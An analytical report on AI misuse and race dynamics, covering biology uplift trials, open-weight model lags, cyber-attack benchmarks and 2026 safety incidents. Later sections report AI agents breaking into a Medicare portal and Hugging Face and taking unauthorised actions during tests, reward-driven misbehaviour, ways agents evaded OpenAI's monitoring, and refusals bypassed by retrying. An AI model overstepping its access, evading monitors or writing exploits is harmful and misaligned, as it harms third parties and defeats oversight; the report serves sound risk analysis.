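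So few people succeeded that the trial was much less informative than its designers had hoped. They had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without it. Experts and people with strong forecasting records, surveyed separately, had predicted 27 and 12 percent. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

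Other measures suggest that the AI gave some help:

- In the task of growing cells, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it (p = 0.059). Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner.
- When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.
- An analysis that combined all five tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

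The combined estimate is the most useful of these numbers for judging the danger, but the researchers chose that analysis after seeing the data. The estimate suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely, at least for novices using mid-2025 models.

The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, separated the process into individual tasks, and simplified some of them. But an attacker could work for longer than eight weeks and might use later and better models.

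### AI help on written tasks

Studies of written and computer-based work find much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI did better than those with only the internet on seven of eight sets of tasks, and their accuracy rose from about 5 percent to about 17 percent.

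Accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half. The paper describes this as "4.16 times more accurate", and a later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the phrase, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so odds grow faster than the probability.

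The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) contains a similar result. Non-experts who used leading models to write a laboratory plan for recreating a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10 percent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 34 percent of the AI group would have.

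| Study | Task | Effect of AI | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Completing three central laboratory tasks | Success rate × 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Hong and colleagues | A typical laboratory task, combined estimate | Success rate × 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Written and computer-based problems | Odds × 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| UK AISI | Writing a feasible laboratory plan | Odds × 4.7 | 2.8 to 7.9 |

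Both results on written work need some qualification. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, only ten people did the work for six of the eight sets of tasks, and they alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order rather than a random one. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI.

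Transformer's news article *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* says the institute tested its result in a real laboratory. The institute did check there whether some plans would work, but the figure of 4.7 is about writing plans. The article also quotes the institute's finding that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a language model. That alone is not evidence of uplift, because some novices might have succeeded without one, as five people did in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

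Zhang and colleagues also found that 90 percent of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. This suggests that the safeguards of mid-2025 did little to slow people down, although some participants may not have tried to get past a refusal.

### Why written and practical results differ

One reason is that laboratory work requires physical skills that are hard to learn from text. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A video can show people what healthy cells look like and how to keep a sample free of contamination, but they still have to practise.

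Novices also find it hard to recognise a wrong answer. The models often recommended incorrect materials for the DNA assembly task. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. An expert might have noticed the mistake or asked a better question. One of the trial's senior authors notes in an essay (METR, 2026) that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Experts had written those questions and included the relevant details, whereas a novice must first work out what has gone wrong and how to describe it.

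People may also fail to use the models well. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. In the laboratory, 40 percent of the participants with AI never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine. However, people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so extra use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

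A written task can also reward finding the right information, which AI does well. AI made no difference on only one set of problems, for which Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key scientific paper. They suspect that this removed most of the AI's advantage, although a mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models may have contributed to the result.

Finally, chance may account for part of the gap. At a starting accuracy of 5 percent, the lower end of Zhang and colleagues' interval corresponds to an improvement of about 2.4 times, just inside the range Hong and colleagues consider plausible for laboratory tasks. The true effects could therefore be closer together than the estimates of 4.16 and 1.42.

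The weakest parts of AI help in these trials could improve quickly. Better models would recommend fewer wrong materials, and a system that watched a novice through a camera could correct mistakes as they happened. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because tools that automate laboratory work could reduce the need for physical skill.

None of these trials measures how much AI helps people who already have some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that AI could help a scientist from a neighbouring field fill gaps in knowledge, while a specialist would mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. There are far fewer trained people than novices, but they are much closer to being able to carry out an attack. If the FBI was right, a specialist sent the anthrax letters of 2001. A little help for trained people could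 therefore matter more than a lot of help for novices.

### An open-weight model and published security fixes

Software attacks avoid many of the obstacles that held back the laboratory novices, because a program can do the work itself. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI reported on a test of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The test concerned the period between when developers publish a fix to a program's code and when users receive it as an update. During that time, the published fix can reveal the weakness it is meant to remove.

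The open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox web browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic found that its closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, can also turn security fixes into attacks, and notes that this work used to depend on a few highly skilled people. The GLM 5.3 result matters more for proliferation because no company can withdraw an open-weight model or monitor its use.

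Epoch's study measures what a model can do in a test set up by researchers who are not novices. It had no comparison group working without AI, so it does not estimate uplift as the biology trials did. A criminal would still need to choose targets, reach them before the update arrived and profit from the attack. But a great many people can afford $1,000, and someone with modest skills could learn to run a system that a more capable person had built.

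Defenders can respond by shortening the time between publishing a repair and delivering it. This is a shared defence, so it works as well against many attackers as against a few. But it depends on users installing updates promptly, which many organisations failed to do before WannaCry.

### Comparing race games with uplift trials

Uplift trials resemble the situation they are meant to represent much more closely than race games do. Participants in the laboratory trial used real equipment and the leading AI models of the time. A race-game player who picks Safe or Unsafe for a £2 prize isn't doing anything an AI company does, and has no staff, investors, regulators or reputation to consider. A race game can test a mathematical model's assumptions about how people respond to incentives, but it cannot predict how careful a particular company will be.

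Race games are easy to repeat and change. To test whether more developers make a race worse, researchers could randomly assign people to races with one, two or four rivals while keeping the rewards for safety the same. To test whether developers neglect the danger they create for others, researchers could let one player's failure wipe out everyone's earnings. Experiments so far have left both questions open. Uplift trials are harder to improve, because a larger one would need more laboratory space and months of work, and the most dangerous tasks cannot be tested safely.

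The racing results may also stay relevant for longer than the uplift results, because people's reactions to a reckless rival may change little over decades, while an uplift estimate applies only to the models tested. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, so it cannot rule out a large benefit from the models available by late 2026.

An uplift estimate also does not translate directly into a probability of disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a future repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. A trial can estimate how much AI improves a volunteer's chance of completing a task, but the danger also depends on how many people would attempt an attack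 and whether they could get the materials, which researchers cannot learn from volunteers in a supervised laboratory.

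## Measurements of how fast capabilities spread

The number of people who could attempt an attack with AI depends partly on how soon new capabilities reach them. Researchers measure this as the lag between a capability's first appearance in a closed frontier model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. They compare an open-weight model's release date with the first date on which customers could use a closed model that scored at least as well on the same test.

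DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days (4.3 months) after OpenAI's o1-preview reached a similar level on 12 September 2024. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) and the forum analysis *How far behind are open models?* (mid-2026) both give this lag, although they use different tests.

At the start of December 2026, the strongest open-weight model in Raschka's comparison was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, Kimi was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach Kimi's score. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so an estimate made on release day gives the smallest gap. By 3 December, Kimi was 93 days behind.

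### Why the estimates range from three to ten months

The research group Epoch AI compares open-weight and closed models on a general index that combines many tests. Its staff have also compared them on visual reasoning, using photographs of furniture assembly, and on computer security. Barry describes the security comparison in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also covers security skills.

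| Source | Date | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Mid-2026 | 9 public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Mid-2026 | 8 private tests | 8–10 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
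| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index | 3 months |

The largest difference is between public and private tests. Anyone can read the questions in a public test, so developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, or adjust a model until it scores well. The forum analysts suspect developers of open-weight models do more of this. They also speculate that the gap is even wider in ordinary work, because the big closed laboratories have more varied data and more feedback from paying customers.

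However, the private tests may exaggerate the gap, which could be shorter than eight months on such tasks. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open-weight models through third-party hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in one private test, FrontierMath, which could have raised its models' scores.

The measured lag also depends on the method of counting. Raschka compares one overall score for each model. The forum analysts instead set thresholds on each test, usually five percentage points apart, and measure the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open-weight model passing it. This method tends to produce longer lags than a comparison of top scores, because a strong new open-weight model can pass several thresholds at once, and closed models may have passed the lower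 ones much earlier. In a discussion of how DeepSeek's V4-Pro might do on one test, the model would have added gaps of five months at the upper thresholds and eight or nine months at a lower one.

It is also hard to say whether the gap is growing. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, is 148.4 to 159.3 points. The frontier takes about nine months to gain the 11 points that range spans, so the gap's increase from three months to four may be noise. The forum analysts found that the gap was smallest when R1 came out and has widened since, while UK AISI found that it narrowed in cyber skills.

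Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against using one set of tests for the whole period, because each test suits the models of a particular era. Once a test becomes easy, leaders and followers get similar scores and the gap seems to disappear. They add that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich. R1 may therefore have been further behind in practice than its scores indicated.

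Defenders most want to know when open-weight models will match today's best closed models, which they cannot read directly from a lag measured from past progress. In May 2026 the average gap on Epoch AI's index was 8 points. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since late 2024. If open-weight models improve at that rate, they will need about seven months to gain 8 points, rather than the four months in the table.

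### A test with 70 tasks and a simulated network

UK AISI tested two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, in two ways. In one, each model had five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding flaws in software, attacking websites and working out how a program functions without its source code. Eighteen tasks suited people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 required one to three years of experience, 19 required three to ten years, and eight required more than ten.

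On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A model starts with access to the network and must work through a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, ending about level with Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older than V4-Pro and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. The range of four to seven months therefore describes only GLM-5.2, the better of the two open-weight models.

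In internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the institute measured a lag of six to ten months. The institute considers the network result weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks, because it has only a few such networks. The testers also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

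Safeguards hardly affected the results. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got round this by trying again a few times.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt at the network used 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. At the developers' advertised prices, it cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro made less progress, however, so a fairer comparison uses only the narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On those, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

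### Kimi K3 and the hardest attacks

In July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish Kimi K3's weights, UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model together. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 steps on the same simulated network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 is further behind the American models than the step counts imply, because the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

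Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven. A success rate of one in ten is still useful to an attacker who can keep trying. At that rate, ten more independent attempts would have about a 65 percent chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the owner. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a way to complete the attack.

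UK AISI and CAISI also used ExploitBench, a test based on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. A model earns credit for each stage of turning a flaw into an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. The best American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

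A lag in months can hide this kind of difference. An open-weight model may be only slightly behind on average and still be unable to do the one thing an attacker needs. Even so, 41 failures do not prove that the ability is absent, because a model that succeeds 7 percent of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of failing on all 41.

The lag also depends on which part of an attack a test covers. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that in targeted tests of finding flaws, GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic kept closed because of its hacking ability. But CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks overall than the strongest closed American models. An attacker who finds a flaw must still exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploiting flaws, so one closed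 release can widen a gap that had been narrowing.

Open-weight developers made up much of that ground within months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports results on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June, though neither completed the hardest network. The institute concluded that the gap had broadly held since July, but because the frontier was moving quickly, the models anyone could download had become much more dangerous.

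### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

An open-weight model is of little use to someone who cannot afford to run it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates how the cost of reaching a given test score changes over time, using the cheapest model that can reach the score at each date. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75 percent on PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents per question.

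Across five tests of mathematics, science and games, the cost of reaching a given level of performance fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell fastest when that level was new, by about 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up.

An attack on Firefox cost roughly $1,000 in Epoch's experiment with published security fixes. If the cost of an equally difficult attack fell at these rates, it would change as follows:

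| Time from now | Falling 13-fold a year | Falling 4.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 year | $77 | $213 |
| 2 years | $6 | $45 |
| 3 years | $0.46 | $10 |

Even at the slower rate, a teenager could afford the attack after three years. This makes a fixed-capability target, in Toner's sense, harder to enforce over time.

None of the five tests measures hacking, so the table is only an illustration. UK AISI's figures suggest that hacking could follow a similar course. Solving the shared tasks with GLM-5.2 cost about 40 percent of what it had cost with Opus 4.6 four months earlier, and three such falls would cut the cost 15-fold in a year. But this comparison covers only one pair of models, from companies with different pricing.

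Estimates of the general trend in cost vary widely. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that costs fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of passing a mathematics test fell 24.5-fold a year for one test and 3.2-fold for another.

Readers of Roodman and Bye's article raised two objections. The first is that investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss, so prices may fall faster than the real cost of computing. The second is that completing a task also involves failed attempts, checking and human supervision, which may not get cheaper as quickly. An attacker also has to spend money or time on these.

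### Running a model and training one

All these figures are for running an existing model. Training one costs far more, but people who download the weights don't have to pay for that, so the cost of running a model determines who can use a published capability. Training costs determine who can recreate a capability that its developer has kept closed. They are the costs that matter in Bergal's case, where very many people can build an unsafe AGI for themselves.

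The amount of computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance is also falling. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a closed model from July 2025, was trained with about 500 trillion trillion arithmetic operations. It scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's index. About six months later, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 after an estimated 5.8 trillion trillion operations, or 86 times fewer.

That comparison probably overstates the progress. Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative, and Grok 4 may have used its computing power inefficiently. GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4, scored 150 with an estimated 66 trillion trillion operations, only 11 times as many as Kimi K2.5. The same problem affects *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a forum post suggesting that the computing needed to catch up may fall 60-fold each year. At some capability levels, its data imply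 a yearly fall of 16- to 26-fold, and one commenter thought even those figures overstated the progress in algorithms.

### From data centres to home computers

Some open-weight models are too large to run on a home computer. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to SecureWorld. Storing each parameter in one byte would take 744 gigabytes of memory, many times what a gaming computer's graphics card holds. Most people would have to rent a server to run the model, and the server's owner could in principle notice what they were doing.

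Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports an August 2025 finding that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. The finding rests on several general measures, including tests of science and general knowledge and people's ratings of chatbot answers. It does not show that a small model could complete a 32-step attack. One programmer who uses both a closed frontier model and a 27-billion-parameter open model wrote, in reply to the forum analysis, that the small model is useful but needs close supervision. A novice attacker might be unable to provide that supervision.

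No hosting company can monitor a model that runs at home. On general tests, models that run at home could match a frontier capability about a year after it first appears. That is longer than the lag for open weights, but short for any defence that requires new equipment or new laws. Toner calls the time available to prepare such defences an "adaptation buffer".

### What a lag leaves out

Published lags are usually measured from the date a company releases a closed model. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company had used a model internally for three months before releasing it, and the published lag was four months, the actual lag would be seven months. The extra three months give the company and anyone it warns more time to prepare, but other defenders may not know that they need to.

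If thieves stole a frontier model's weights, they would have its capabilities without the usual lag between frontier and open-weight models, and public tests would not show this. Someone who gets past a closed model's safeguards also doesn't have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger model's answers, makes the lag depend on what the leading companies sell. The developer still needs computing power, but it doesn't have to discover for itself how to produce good answers, so it can come close to the leaders with much less money. Faster progress at the frontier can also help followers improve faster, since each new model gives them better answers to copy.

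The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation, or training on another model's outputs, as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor results on the hardest attacks. A model trained this way learns best what its teacher shows most often, and a closed model that refuses to write such attacks provides few examples. This could explain why a follower does well on general tests and badly on ExploitBench. If so, abilities that companies withhold may spread more slowly than those they sell, and the lags measured so far would be a poor guide to how fast withheld abilities spread.

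The lag also depends on whether a few companies publish their models' weights. On 3 December 2026, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier in Raschka's comparison. If Chinese companies had kept their models closed and nobody elsewhere had published anything better than Ergo, the gap would have been about six months instead of three. Many people can now use a model close to the frontier, but they did not build it, and they will get the next one only if a developer publishes it or somebody leaks it.

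### Computing power at the frontier

The number of companies that can afford to train a frontier model remains small. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Much of this money goes to serving customers rather than training, but a company needs revenue from those customers to pay for its next model.

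China's largest developers also have much less hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Huawei's systems to improve substantially by 2030, although export controls limit how fast the company can expand. A developer can therefore be only a few months behind in test scores while having far less computing power. More hardware still matters, because it lets a company run more copies of a model and try more ideas for the next one.

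Access to existing capabilities can widen greatly even if no new developer joins the leading group. Suppose the best model costs $1 billion to train today, the leader's training budget grows fourfold a year, and the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls tenfold a year. In two years, the leader would spend $16 billion on its newest model, while training a model as good as today's best from scratch would cost $10 million. Thousands of companies and most governments could afford $10 million, but very few could afford $16 billion.

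## What developers and misusers have done so far

The race account predicts that frontier developers will weaken their precautions because of their rivals. The proliferation account predicts that people with access to AI will do harm they could not otherwise have done. Cases that seem to fit each prediction are easy to find but hard to interpret, because a developer might have been just as careless without rivals and a criminal might have committed the same crime without AI.

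### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the abilities they consider dangerous and the precautions they will take with models that have them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, then announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

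GovAI's policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also indicate that they consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. A company that reasons this way might lower its safeguards after a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker ones.

This makes some sense when the danger is misuse. If a rival's model will already help anyone make a poison, a second company prevents little harm by refusing to help. But it makes much less sense for loss of control, where each additional unsafe system is a new source of danger.

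If each company in turn made its misuse filters slightly weaker than the weakest rival's, no single step would add much risk, but after several rounds all the filters could be poor. A promise like OpenAI's to remain more protective would prevent this if every company made it and kept it. The clauses show that companies have planned for a race, but not that any of them has lowered a safeguard because of one.

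### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the company's commitment to pause development if it could not meet those requirements. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

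Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This is close to the race account, except that Anthropic says the situation "has not yet arisen". The company changed its policy because it expected rivals to be careless, much as the teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model cut safety because they expect the others to do so.

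Competition was probably not the only reason. Anthropic had found its lists of required controls "overly rigid" and had conceded in 2024 that nobody could yet measure precisely how far a model was from a dangerous threshold. Those problems might have led a company without rivals to loosen the rules too, but they do not explain why Anthropic made its remaining promises to delay depend on what competitors do. The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that blaming competitive pressure oversimplifies the change but "doesn't seem wrong".

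The company now promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations:

- Anthropic clearly leads, and no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- All the competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can make strong safety arguments of their own. Anthropic will then wait until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

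Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but does not commit to doing so.

Anthropic bases its definition of "highly capable" on a threshold for automated research. The threshold is met if AI could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on its overall progress and the models it expected to build. Anthropic did not think its newest released model had met the threshold by itself.

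Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With rivals that close, Anthropic could hardly claim that none of them would soon have a similar model. The policy does not require Anthropic to wait unless all of those rivals can show strong precautions.

### Shorter tests and a disputed safeguard

Haste should be easiest to see in testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its o3 model for dangers, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the work blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That may be partly true, but one person who had tested GPT-4 said it took two months to discover some of its dangerous abilities. A fast automated test may miss an ability that nobody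 has thought to test for.

Some staff have blamed commercial priorities more generally. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A company with no competitors can also put products ahead of safety, so Leike's complaint is weaker evidence of a race than the testers' accounts.

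The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, argues in Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies tend to put releasing a model ahead of their commitments when the two conflict. One of its examples is GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI classified the model's hacking ability as "High", which the Midas Project says should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI interpreted its framework as requiring these safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods, which it said this model could not do.

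The dispute shows how easily a company can interpret its own rules in its favour, but not that a competitor's release date influenced the decision. To establish that, investigators would need internal messages or testimony from the people who made the decision.

### AI agents that left their tests

Several incidents in 2026 involved AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves, such as running programs and visiting websites. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent hacked the Medicare Statistics Portal, a website about Australia's public health insurance, in June and accessed public and non-public files. The Australian government did not learn of the hack until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) also reports delays within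 the government.

Several OpenAI models also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. At Anthropic, researchers found four cases of Claude models gaining access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four to hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the test connected to the real internet.

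Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did. That search missed some transcripts. The company discovered the fourth case in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

UK AISI had a similar problem when it tested Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 attempts, it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

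The companies' explanations concern training more than competition. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies point to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward and may discover harmful ways of earning it. Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in from outside, thought the agents were trying to get a high score rather than pursuing a long-term plan. Anthropic says Mythos 5 kept believing it was in a simulation despite evidence that it was not.

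There are some signs of haste. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames poor operational security and two faults in its models: self-serving reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. It had described both faults in documents about earlier models, which means it kept building more capable systems before it had solved them. Anthropic also now blocks most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, a simple precaution it might have taken sooner if it had been in less of a hurry.

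But a monopolist could also have set up a test badly. UK AISI has no models to sell and no rival to beat, yet it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on ai.rud.is, describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological misuse. The company had not noticed the gap, so it was more likely a mistake than a decision to save time. Rivalry better explains how soon such capable models arrived than the particular mistakes that let them out. Their early arrival still matters, because a badly configured test does far more damage if the model inside can hack.

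### Outside reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through their own misbehaviour. It reasoned that the models probably lacked strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that existing precautions would probably stop the harm. Even so, it raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

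In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the "low" rating was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers say they did not change their conclusions.

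A second review had much more access to the company's data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

In October METR also published a test of the system OpenAI uses to watch agents inside the company. The testers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and some training runs had no monitoring when they began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models.

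None of these reviews tried to establish whether competition caused the weaknesses, but they still matter to the race account. If Anthropic's models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, the company loses that protection as it makes them more capable. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

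### Models held back

Developers have also accepted delays that a simple race model would not predict. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. Beginning in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the teams had to meet security goals before returning to their old jobs. Anthropic also restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April because of the model's hacking ability.

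On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had also postponed some public releases until it could improve its filters against misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

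Six weeks is a substantial delay if the leading American companies are only a few months apart, since it would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. A newly listed stock can move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster.

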